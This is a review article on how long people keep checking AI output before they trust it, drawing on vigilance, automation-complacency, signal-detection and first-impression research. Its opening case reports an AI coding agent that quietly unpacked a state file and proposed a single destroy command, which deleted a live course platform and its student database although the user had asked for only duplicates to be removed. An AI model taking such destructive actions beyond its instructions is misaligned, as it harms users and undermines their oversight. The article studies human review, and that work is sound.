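# How Long People Keep Checking AI Output Before They Trust It

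## What checking is, and how its decline is measured

Human review of AI output means that a person reads, tests or approves the output before anyone acts on it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and companies that sell chatbots tell users to check the answers, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Review works only while the person keeps looking for errors, and people often check less after seeing a system do well for a while. Researchers disagree about how long people keep checking and what makes them stop.

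On the evening of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online school DataTalks.Club, was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs commands. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a state file recording what exists. Early on, the agent's plan listed about a hundred new resources, when Grigorev expected five or six. He stopped the agent, asked why, and learned that his new laptop lacked the state file, so Terraform had no record of the infrastructure already running. He told the agent to delete only the new duplicates and went to his old computer to fetch the file.

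The agent unpacked that file into the working folder without Grigorev noticing. It then proposed to finish the clean-up with a single destroy command, because this "would be cleaner and simpler". That looked logical to him, and he let it run. But the state file now described his live course platform, so about an hour into the job the command deleted the platform's network, its servers and a database holding two and a half years of students' work. Amazon took a day to restore the data. In an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said of the moment before the deletion, "I could have checked." He also described the incident in a newsletter post published as alexeyondata, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

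### Coherence, checking, trust and reliance

An output is *coherent* when it is fluent, consistent and plausible on its face, whether or not it is correct. A *subtle error* leaves the output coherent, so only checking reveals it. The destroy command was a subtle error because it looked right, whereas the list of a hundred resources looked wrong. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports another subtle error, described by David Loker of the code-review firm CodeRabbit, in code that looked perfectly valid but rested on false assumptions about the firm's own system and would have taken down its database. An output can also be correct without being coherent, such as a clumsy translation that gets every fact right.

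A coherent answer can also seem to be backed by evidence when it gives no source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 chatbot answers that users had replied to. About 32% invoked research, reports or experts, but 1.3% contained a written-out web address. The true gap is wide but somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because the detector over-counted appeals to authority and the saved records had lost some sources.

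*Checking* is any act that could reveal an error in an output, such as reading closely, running a test, recomputing a figure or opening the source. A *reviewer* is anyone supposed to catch the errors, whether a user, a paid rater or an overseer. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted page of company figures. One spends thirty-four minutes comparing the page with the companies' filings and corrects two wrong figures. The other reads it through once, is pleased with it and hands it over after six minutes.

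Both analysts *rely* on the draft, because reliance means acting on an output, whatever one believes about it. They may also *trust* it equally. Trust is the belief that the output is right, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adds two terms for reliance that goes wrong. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

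Take the careful analyst and vary one thing at a time:

- A software update makes the drafts read more smoothly and leaves the figures alone. Only coherence has changed.
- The analyst reads a news story about AI mistakes and would now rate the drafts lower, but goes on comparing and sending them exactly as before. Only trust has changed.
- The firm decides that clients should receive hand-written briefs, with the AI draft kept as a cross-check. The analyst thinks no worse of the drafts and compares them just as carefully, but no longer sends them. Only reliance has changed.
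- The filings database goes offline for a week and the analyst sends the drafts uncompared. Only checking has changed, and neither a trust survey nor a count of accepted drafts would register it.

People's trust in AI does not always match their behavior. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because nothing else was available at two in the morning. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) asked 153 frequent chatbot users how far they trust a chatbot's answers and whether they double-check before acting on them. The correlation was .01, with a 95% confidence interval from −.15 to .17. This is weaker evidence of independence than it appears, because each attitude was measured with a single self-reported item, and the correlation moved to −.12 when Pyae dropped five people who had given the same answer to every question.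 A modest link is quite possible. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked seven fewer of nine figures when told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were. The reviewer was a language model with explicit costs in its prompt, so people may behave differently, but the result suggests that beliefs about a specific system's error rate may affect checking where general trust does not. In either case, trust ratings are a poor substitute for observing what reviewers do.

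Checking is hard to observe. In Pyae's survey, 67% of users agreed that they double-check. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 29% of the replies to checkable answers asked for support or disputed the answer. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of users and the second is a share of replies, and a chat log doesn't show when a user checks an answer in a textbook.

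Counting edits is no better as a measure. In *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, physicians' revisions per document fell from 1.36 to 1.26 after their hospital switched on AI drafting, though the difference from a control group was not statistically significant. Fewer revisions could mean that the drafts were better or that physicians read them less closely, and we can't tell which without a count of the errors in the drafts.

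### Four clocks

"How long" can mean seconds of exposure to one output, words read within one document, outputs reviewed within one session, or weeks of using a system. Grigorev's lapse is measured in outputs reviewed within one session, because he questioned an early output and accepted a later one the same evening.

Results on one timescale do not convert into results on another. Suppose an experiment finds that people's opinion of an essay settles after ten seconds. A reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each of 100 outputs passes the ten-second mark a hundred times in fifty minutes, and the experiment does not show whether the hundredth output gets less care than the first. The likely causes also differ. A night's sleep clears the fatigue of a long session but not the confidence built up over months of good results, so a reviewer can start Monday morning rested and still check less than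 they did months earlier.

If the cautious reviewers quit early, average checking falls on any of these clocks even though no individual has changed. Biswas and Lin found a similar problem with averages. Users who had just questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but this association shrank to between −3 and +8 points, depending on the method, when turns were compared only within the same conversation. Most of the apparent habit of questioning came from differences between conversations, since users questioned many answers in some and hardly any in others. To show that individuals check less, a study has to follow the same reviewers throughout.

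### Telling errors from correct work

Even when a study follows the same reviewers over time, counting only the errors they catch is not enough, for reasons set out in signal detection theory.

A reviewer's judgment of an output has four possible outcomes. Flagging a wrong output is a *hit*, and passing it is a *miss*. Flagging a correct output is a *false alarm*, and passing it is a correct pass. The theory assumes that each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, so the reviewer needs a threshold above which to flag outputs and below which to pass them. *Sensitivity* (d′) measures how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from correct ones. It is the distance between the two groups' average levels of suspicion, in units of their spread. The *criterion* (c) measures how readily the reviewer flags outputs.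 It is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag.

Both follow from two proportions, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out. With H for the share of wrong outputs flagged and F for the share of correct outputs flagged,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

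Now give 100 outputs, 10 of them wrong, to two reviewers, Ana and Ben.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged (hits) | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Wrong outputs passed (misses) | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Correct outputs flagged (false alarms) | 9 of 90 | 36 of 90 |
| Correct outputs passed | 81 of 90 | 54 of 90 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.12 | 1.09 |
| Criterion c | 0.22 | −0.29 |

Ana and Ben both have a *catch rate*, the share of the errors present that a reviewer detects, of 80%. But Ana is a much better reviewer, because Ben matches her catch rate by flagging text more readily. Nearly half of Ana's 17 flags point to a real error, compared with fewer than one in five of Ben's 44.

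The distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters most when a catch rate falls. Suppose that after a long run of good outputs Ana catches only about 5 errors in 10. If her false alarms have dropped from 9 to about 2, her sensitivity is unchanged and her criterion has risen. She can still tell errors from good outputs but has become more reluctant to object. If her false alarms have instead climbed to about 27, her criterion is unchanged and her sensitivity has fallen sharply. These two problems probably need different remedies, even though they produce the same catch rate.

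Sensitivity in this sense varies with the evidence a reviewer collects. A subtle error looks like correct work until someone checks it, so a reviewer who doesn't check flags wrong and right outputs at the same rate, and d′ is zero however expert the reviewer is.

An experiment with intelligence analysts illustrates how the two measures are used. The analysts learned to recognise AI-generated images from 50 AI images and only 7 real ones, so they might simply have learned to answer "AI" more often. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports a rise of 0.36 in d′ and no statistically significant change in criterion, which makes that explanation unlikely. The same method can be used to study how people review AI text and code, but the 0.36 figure applies only to images.

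Some studies of AI advice reverse the labels. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a hit as accepting correct advice and a false alarm as accepting incorrect advice, which would be a miss in error-spotting.

Many published studies report a catch rate but no false-alarm rate. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors (called seeded errors) in ten psychology papers and had AI tools review them. The best tool caught 71. Litvak did not measure false positives, so that tool may have been discerning or may have flagged a great deal, and a tool that flagged every sentence might have scored close to 100. Every tool missed the same seven errors, and in all seven Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake, which left nothing on the page to look odd.

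### Catch rate and escape rate

People who use reviewed work care less about the catch rate than about what gets through. The *escape rate* is the share of all outputs that leave review with an undetected error. It depends on the reviewer and on the AI:

escape rate = error rate × (1 − catch rate),

where the *error rate* is the share of outputs that contain an error before review. With 10 wrong outputs in 100 and a catch rate of 80%, two errors escape and the escape rate is 2%.

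Suppose the AI then improves until only 2 outputs in 100 are wrong, while the reviewer becomes less careful and catches only half of them. The escape rate has fallen from 2% to 1%, so anyone who tracks only that number will conclude that review has improved. If the AI then meets an unfamiliar kind of task and its error rate returns to 10%, a reviewer who still catches half the errors will miss 5 wrong outputs in every 100, two and a half times as many as at the start.

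A falling error rate can also hide a rise in total harm when volume grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals rises by 50%.

However, a steep fall in the catch rate can be a sensible response to a better AI rather than a sign of negligence. Lijo models a worker who knows the AI's true error rate and weighs time spent checking against time lost to missed errors. In one worked case, an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to unwind if missed. The worker's best policy is to check less as the AI improves, keeping the escape rate at about 0.85%. The catch rate is then about 92% when the AI is wrong one time in ten, and about 58% when it is wrong one time in fifty. Whether the escape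 rate stays exactly constant depends on the model's assumption about how quickly people find errors.

### Four views of when checking stops

Grigorev's evening fits four accounts of that decline. The first is that people decide in the first seconds, from a brief impression of an output, and "cleaner and simpler" sounded right to him at once. The second is that checking fades over a run of good outputs, which researchers call automation complacency. By then the agent had been deleting duplicates for some time without visible harm. The third, more economic account is that people stop when another check no longer seems worth the effort, and Grigorev was confident that the clean-up could not touch the live platform. The fourth is that most people never start checking. He had switched off the agent's permission prompts before the first plan appeared, and he may have noticed the hundred resources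 only because the number was absurd.

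## The view that people decide in the first seconds

If people decide at a glance, another minute with the destroy command would only have made Grigorev more confident in it. More generally, a reviewer who spends five minutes on an output might catch little more than one who spends five seconds, because both decide at the start and the extra time adds confidence. Most of the evidence for this view comes from research on *thin slices*, which are very short samples of behavior or appearance from which people form a judgment, and from experiments that show people web pages for a fraction of a second.

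### Faces, teachers and web pages

Willis and Todorov (2006), in *First impressions*, showed people unfamiliar faces for 100, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds. They ran five experiments, one each on attractiveness, likeability, trustworthiness, competence and aggressiveness, and compared the ratings with those from people who had no time limit. Ratings made after 100 milliseconds already correlated highly with the ratings made without a time limit, and longer exposure did not significantly raise the correlation for any trait.

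When exposure increased from 100 to 500 milliseconds, judgments became more negative, quicker and more confident. From 500 to 1,000 milliseconds the judgments hardly changed, but people grew still more confident about some traits, and Willis and Todorov suggest that additional time may do little except raise confidence. This finding is the best single result for the view that people decide at once. But in the same experiments, longer exposure also produced more differentiated impressions of a person.

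Brief impressions can also be accurate. *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) pooled 38 results in which strangers judged people from at most five minutes of behavior and researchers compared those judgments with a separate measure, such as whether the person was lying or how a supervisor rated a therapist. The average correlation was .39. It was .33 for samples under thirty seconds and .45 for samples of four to five minutes, with no significant trend across sample lengths.

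A year later, in *Half a Minute* (1993), Ambady and Rosenthal showed nine students three silent ten-second clips of each of 13 university teachers. The students rated each teacher's manner on 15 qualities, such as warmth, confidence and honesty. Their combined ratings correlated at .76 with end-of-semester evaluations from the teachers' own students. With 13 high-school teachers, and a principal's ratings in place of student evaluations, the correlation was .68. Ambady and Rosenthal then cut the clips to five and two seconds and showed them to new judges.

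| Length of each of the three clips | University teachers | High-school teachers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | .76 | .68 |
| 5 seconds | .44 | .47 |
| 2 seconds | .71 | .31 |

None of the differences between clip lengths was statistically significant, so six seconds of silent video may serve about as well as thirty. But with 13 teachers in a group, only a very large difference could have reached significance. The .31 in the bottom row is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.3 to .7.

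The figures also come from panels of judges. In the first experiment, the average rating of nine judges had a reliability of .85, while a single judge's had a reliability of .36. This implies that a single judge's ratings would have correlated with the student evaluations at roughly .5, and AI output often has just one reviewer.

Later evidence slightly weakens the claim that longer exposure adds nothing. The 1992 analysis compared different studies, which is a rough way to measure the effect of length. *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions* reports five studies that compared short slices with the full five-minute recordings. One-minute slices lost some predictive power, while two-minute slices lost relatively little for five of the six behaviors coded. More exposure seems to help, but most of the benefit comes early.

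Web pages are a closer comparison to AI output. Lindgaard, Fernandes and colleagues (2006), in *Attention web designers*, asked people to rate the visual appeal of home pages shown for 500 milliseconds and, in a later experiment, for 50. Tuch, Presslaber and colleagues (2012), in *The role of visual complexity and prototypicality regarding first impression of websites*, report that the ratings at the two speeds correlated at .97, and that ratings after 500 milliseconds correlated at .98 with ratings after unlimited viewing. In their own experiments, a page's visual complexity and its resemblance to a typical site of its kind affected how attractive people found it after 17 milliseconds.

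At this speed, trust is hard to separate from visual appeal. Lindgaard, Dudek and colleagues (2011), in *An exploration of relations between visual appeal, trustworthiness and perceived usability*, had people judge all three qualities from 50-millisecond views and found that appeal largely drove the other two. It is less clear whether an individual's snap judgments of trust are stable. Tuch and colleagues summarize a 2009 experiment by Albert and colleagues in which 64 people twice rated their trust in the same pages after 50 milliseconds. The average ratings for each page correlated significantly across the two rounds, but only about half of the participants gave consistent ratings.

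### From a face to a page of text

A high correlation between quick and slow judgments shows that people agree with one another, or with their later selves, but not that they are right. Willis and Todorov compared hurried ratings of trustworthiness with unhurried ones, and neither set of ratings shows whether the people in the pictures were trustworthy. This is hardly a problem for visual appeal, since there is no fact for the viewer to get wrong. Viewers can be wrong about usability, and their quick ratings of it are also very stable (.92 at 50 milliseconds), yet the study that cites this figure is titled *Expected usability is not a valid indicator of experienced usability*.

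The thin-slice research does include lie detection, a test that has right answers and resembles error-spotting. Ambady and Rosenthal note in their 1992 analysis that people judging whether someone is lying rarely score above 65%, where guessing would score 50%. Consistent with this, honesty ratings from the ten-second clips in their teacher study correlated with the evaluations at .32 and .42, lower than the combined ratings did, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

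A more basic reason to doubt that the accuracy of thin slices carries over to AI output is that an error may appear in only one place. A teacher's enthusiasm is present throughout the lesson, so almost any ten seconds will contain some of it, but a sample of a report will miss a wrong figure that appears elsewhere. Even a sample that includes the figure won't make a subtle error obvious. People may form impressions of AI text as fast as they do of faces, but those impressions can be accurate only about qualities that run through the whole text, such as its style.

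How fast could an impression of text be? An adult reads about four words a second, so 100 milliseconds is less than one word. Anything that works at the speed of the face experiments has to work without reading. Layout qualifies, because headings, bullet points and sheer length are visible at once. Robins and Holmes, in a 2008 experiment that Tuch and colleagues summarize, showed people the same content in plainer and more attractive designs, and they judged the attractive versions more credible. They had unlimited time, however, so the result shows that design matters and leaves open how quickly. (Whether polished writing reduces checking is a separate matter, for a later section.)

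Chatbot users can form an impression from the wait for an answer, before they see its layout or have anything to read. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the pause before an answer's first word. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds, and less useful than those who waited 9. The delay did not change their logged behavior. A longer delay doesn't always help, since an older experiment found that people judged slow predictions from an algorithm to be less accurate and relied on them less.

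A chatbot's friendly opening is probably not what decides whether people trust it, even though they can notice its tone within a sentence or two. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm a chatbot was and how far it tailored its answers to the user. In every version, between 38% and 44% of participants changed their decision from approval to rejection after talking to it. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted reliance, and that link was modest.

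The opening lines may matter more for their content than for the first impression they make. Chatbots often put the answer first, so someone who stops reading after ten seconds and forty words may already have what they came for. That person would look exactly like someone convinced by a first impression, despite having stopped for a different reason.

Code and agents also offer cues at a glance, such as tidy indentation, a short list of steps, or a command that finishes without an error message. These cues can raise or lower trust. Grigorev saw immediately that the first plan was absurd, so he stopped the agent. A first impression is therefore different from a decision to stop checking, and a bad one may prompt people to start checking.

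Experiments on actual text suggest that time beyond the first few seconds is useful. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judged whether texts were true and whether an AI had written them. The median judgment took 34 seconds. Judgments slower than that were right about truth 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the faster half, and right about authorship 56.4% of the time, compared with 47.8%. If people always decided in the first seconds, the slower judgments should have been no more accurate. But the comparison is exploratory, and the slower half may contain more careful people. It also can't rule out that some readers decided in the first second and kept reading for another thirty.

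The best evidence for an early decision to rely on AI comes from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an "advisor", the language model GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was correct. The first four conversations covered questions the students had answered with especially high confidence, 91% on average. In the first conversation, before the advisor had any track record, students who had disagreed with it switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. The average conversation lasted 1.2 minutes.

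A majority of students gave up an answer they had felt sure of for a wrong one, on the word of an advisor they had known for about a minute. This is hard to reconcile with the view that reliance has to build up over a run of good outputs. Reliance did change with experience. Students adopted an always-correct advisor's answer in 80% of disagreements in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth, while the rate for an always-wrong advisor fell from 56% to 35%. But these students learned the correct answer after every conversation. Across the experiments without such feedback, people followed a consistently wrong advisor 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%.

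Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about checking from this study. Jones and colleagues told participants not to consult outside sources, so they could check the advisor only by thinking harder or questioning it. They may have relied on it because they couldn't look the answer up. The students also had a minute of argument, which is much longer than a glance, and some of the reasons they heard were presumably quite persuasive.

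### Errors early, errors late

If first impressions stick, an AI that makes its mistakes late should keep more of its users' trust than one that makes the same mistakes early. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested this with 111 people and a simulated program that identified insects and other arthropods from photographs. About half of the participants had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the rest knew little or nothing about it. Everyone saw the same 40 images, each with the program's label and a highlighted region that supposedly explained it. The program got 19 right and 21 wrong. Half of the participants saw all the correct labels first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five images.

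The order made no significant difference for the novices. They trusted the program throughout and greatly overestimated its accuracy, even though it was wrong more often than right. This was probably because, as Nourani and colleagues say, the novices couldn't tell when it was wrong.

The order did affect the experts. Those who saw the errors first started with low trust, and it mostly stayed low although the program made no mistakes in the second half. Of these 27 people, 11 said they had distrusted the program throughout, and only 8 reported that their trust had risen. One participant noticed that the program had improved but had already given up on it because its misidentifications "were too scandalous". The experts who saw the correct labels first started with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared, and 21 of the 28 described doing so.

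This is a first impression that lasts, but in the direction that should worry us less. A bad start produced lasting distrust. A good start, which is what might lull a reviewer, did not stop experts from noticing that the program had got worse. The "first impression" here also took minutes, since the whole session lasted about twenty, so the result supports a slower process than the one in the face experiments. (What happens after a single visible error is a matter for a later section.)

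Even the reassuring half of this result may not hold for ordinary review. The participants had to rate their confidence in every label, which kept them looking at every image. A reviewer who is free to skim might stop looking after twenty correct labels and never see the errors that would have changed their mind. Participants showed a hint of this in the experiment, tending to consult the highlighted explanation when they found an error but not necessarily when the label seemed right. The errors were also frequent, and plain enough for someone with training to recognize. If they had been subtle, the order would probably have made as little difference to experts who didn't check as it did to the novices.

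*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) also found that order matters, in an experiment with text that varied the order of sources and not the timing of errors. The 278 participants rated four Amazon products from the description alone, again after reading either an AI summary of the customer reviews or four of the reviews themselves, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers edited the summaries to be positive or negative, so they sometimes contradicted the reviews. A summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it first, and by about 0.4 when they read it after the reviews. The reviews were about equally influential in either position.

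The AI summary made a strong first impression, but when it conflicted with the reviews behind it, reading those reviews changed people's attitude in more than three-quarters of cases. The survey showed people the reviews, though, whereas a shopper has to choose to scroll down to them. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on the links that followed. Those people may have stopped searching because of their first impression, or because the summary had answered their question.

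People also bring expectations from earlier tasks to their first look at an output. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people the same simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different accuracy in each. A rating of the assistant's accuracy that was ten percentage points higher at the end of one task went with a rating about three to four points higher at the start of the next, although accuracy on the earlier task was little guide to accuracy on the new one. Within a task, people revised their estimates in the right direction but by about half as much as the evidence warranted. If the results justified a drop from 80% to 70%, a typical participant would have gone to about 75%.

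These beliefs were also the main predictor of whether people accepted the assistant's output. Someone who approves an output within two seconds may therefore be acting on what they saw in the previous fifty outputs, or in a different task. Similarly, we can't tell from the speed of Grigorev's decision how much it depended on the wording of the proposal and how much on the uneventful clean-up before it.

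## The view that checking fades over a run of good outputs

If checking fades with experience, the smooth deletions earlier that evening mattered more to Grigorev's decision than the wording of the proposal. Psychologists have studied such declines since the 1940s in people who watch dials, cockpit gauges and X-ray images. They have found at least four causes, and each would produce the same falling curve on a chart of errors caught:

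- The *vigilance decrement* is a fall in detection as people spend longer watching for rare events.
- *Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system that has been reliable.
- The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.
- *Habituation* is a weakening response to a prompt that keeps appearing in the same form.

We can test which cause is responsible by changing the reviewer's situation and seeing whether the catch rate recovers, because each cause would produce a different pattern.

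| Cause | If the reviewer rests | If errors become common | If the prompts vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Recovers, then declines again | Declines more slowly | Little change, unless the new prompt works as an interruption |
| Automation complacency | Stays low, because the system's record is the same | Recovers if the reviewer notices the errors | Little change |
| Prevalence effect | Stays low | Recovers, with more false alarms | Little change |
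| Habituation | Recovers partly, then fades again | Little change | Recovers |

### Mackworth's clock

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published a test of vigilance in British military personnel. Each person watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial in single steps and reported the occasional double step. As the session went on, participants detected fewer double steps and took longer to respond. The decline was robust after the first half hour, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research.

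The review also reproduces detection curves from three laboratories where about 30 signals appeared per hour. In one, detection fell from near 85% to about 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other. These losses are substantial, but all three groups still caught more than half the signals.

Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Ten years later, Jenkins found that 30-second interruptions every five minutes also markedly reduced the decline. Because a phone call can reverse it, this decline is unlikely to explain why someone checks less in March than in January.

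Researchers still disagree about what declines. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that watchers raise their criterion, becoming more reluctant to report a doubtful signal. Mackworth and Taylor concluded in the same year that sensitivity falls. In a 1969 experiment, also described in *The vigilance decrement*, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of displays containing a target from 2% to 36%. Sensitivity held steady over time, and the criterion rose slightly, more so when targets were rare.

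Watchers may also stop paying attention for stretches, as Jerison and Pickett suggested in 1963. This is hard to distinguish from a higher criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Ana, for example, flagged 8 of 10 wrong outputs and 9 of 90 correct ones. If she now passes half of all outputs unread but judges the rest as well as before, she will flag about 4 wrong outputs and 4 or 5 correct ones. Her measured d′ will fall from 2.12 to 1.39, and her criterion will rise from 0.22 to 0.95.

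### Steady machines and complacent monitors

The best-known evidence on complacency comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In two experiments, 40 people operated a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the aircraft for malfunctions. The system sometimes missed one, and the participant then had to catch it.

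*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes more fully what appears to be the first of these experiments, which had 24 participants. Each ten-minute block had sixteen malfunctions, in which a pointer drifted away from the middle of one of four gauges. When the automation missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

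One group had automation of constant reliability, which always caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for half of the group and 9 for the other half. For a second group, the automation alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also to supervise the automation, which they said was imperfect.

In the first ten minutes the two groups did not differ significantly. In each of the eleven blocks that followed, people with variable automation caught significantly more of the malfunctions that the automation missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. According to the 1993 paper, a substantial difference began at about 20 minutes, the figure usually given for how long complacency takes to appear.

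That answer is less solid than it seems, because the 20 minutes refer to a gap between two groups. According to the 1992 report, detection in the constant group "remained at a low level", so it did not start high and then fall. Both groups had detected malfunctions well in practice, when they did the whole job by hand. Detection seems to have dropped as soon as the automation took over, and much of the later gap came from improvement in the other group. The experiment is good evidence that monitoring stays poor under steady automation, but weaker evidence that it starts out good and gradually declines.

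With steady automation, people whose system missed 7 of every 16 malfunctions were no more watchful than people whose system missed 2. If complacency were a response to a good record, the worse system should have kept people more alert. One possible explanation is that people who rarely looked at the gauges didn't know how bad the record was, since a malfunction that nobody caught corrected itself after ten seconds and left no trace.

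Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that consistency would matter, drawing on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of a *premature cognitive commitment*. This is an attitude that a person forms on first meeting a device and that later encounters of the same kind reinforce. On this view, complacency depends partly on first impressions, and a run of similar results would preserve them.

For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off, so participants had to catch all 16 malfunctions in each block. The constant group improved but did not reach the level of the variable group. The sudden increase in errors therefore restored only some of the group's monitoring in the time available.

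Complacency also occurred only when people had other work to do. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or variable. If boredom were the cause, people should have done worse when they were only monitoring, since watching gauges is duller than flying.

A later experiment separates complacency from tiredness more directly. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), participants completed three half-hour sessions on a similar simulator. All of them detected few automation failures during the first 40 minutes. In the middle of the second session, some had to do the monitoring by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed, and afterwards they caught significantly more failures than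 before. Because those ten minutes gave them extra work rather than rest, recovery from tiredness is unlikely to explain the improvement.

### Following the aid

People can also give an automated recommendation more weight than the other available evidence warrants, which is called *automation bias*. It leads to *omission errors*, in which people miss a problem because no alert appeared, and *commission errors*, in which they follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it.

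*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students made eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and said what to do. The researchers told this half that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

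The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), and students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the students could have detected by looking elsewhere on the screen. They followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, summarise this line of research as showing that people with a reliable but imperfect aid do worse than people with none. In this experiment, they did worse only on the events the aid missed. Across all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 and those without it to about 84. A firm that judged the aid by overall results would have kept it, and would have had no reason to suspect that its staff were missing two in five of the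 events the aid did not announce.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. It was right 94% of the time, and on average they guessed about 82%. Many of them therefore followed an instrument they believed was wrong nearly one time in five, even though a perfect instrument was beside it. The more bad instructions students thought the aid gave, the fewer of them they tended to follow (a correlation of −.44). The feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task was a stronger predictor of following bad instructions (.66). These correlations come from 39 people who filled out a questionnaire after the flights, so some of their answers may be after-the-fact explanations of their behavior.

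Skitka reports totals for the whole session, so the results don't show whether the students grew more dependent on the aid or depended on it from the first flight. Automation bias could therefore occur even if checking doesn't fade.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people distribute attention. When a person has several things to do and one of them appears to be handled reliably, attention moves to the others. The person then misses faults that the automation fails to report, and follows wrong instructions without looking at the evidence that contradicts them.

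This explanation fits the finding that complacency disappeared when people had nothing else to do. It also implies that expertise offers little protection, since an expert who is looking elsewhere will miss errors just as a novice would. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners, that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

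The conclusion about training is a little too strong. In a second experiment with 144 students, working alone or in pairs, Skitka compared three kinds of instruction. Students told only that they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong ones. Those told that they must verify followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement, but those taught about omission and commission errors, and how they happen, followed 2.59. Neither this training nor a second crew member reduced omission errors. This makes sense if attention is the problem, because a missing announcement, unlike a wrong instruction, gives a trained person nothing to be suspicious of.

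Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 essay "Ironies of Automation" that such failures follow from the way engineers divide the work. Engineers automate a task to remove human error, and the person who used to do it becomes a passive monitor. But people are poor at passive monitoring, as Qadir and Mumtaz explain in their summary of the essay, and their skills weaken once they stop doing the task. Meanwhile, the situations that still need a person are the ones that demand skilled judgment. A better machine therefore makes the remaining human job harder to do well, because the person has less to see on an ordinary day and has had less practice when something does go wrong.

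### Rare errors

People miss more when errors are rare, and not only because of fatigue and overconfidence. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that people searching images in the laboratory missed far more targets when few of the images contained one. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% of images or fewer contain one.

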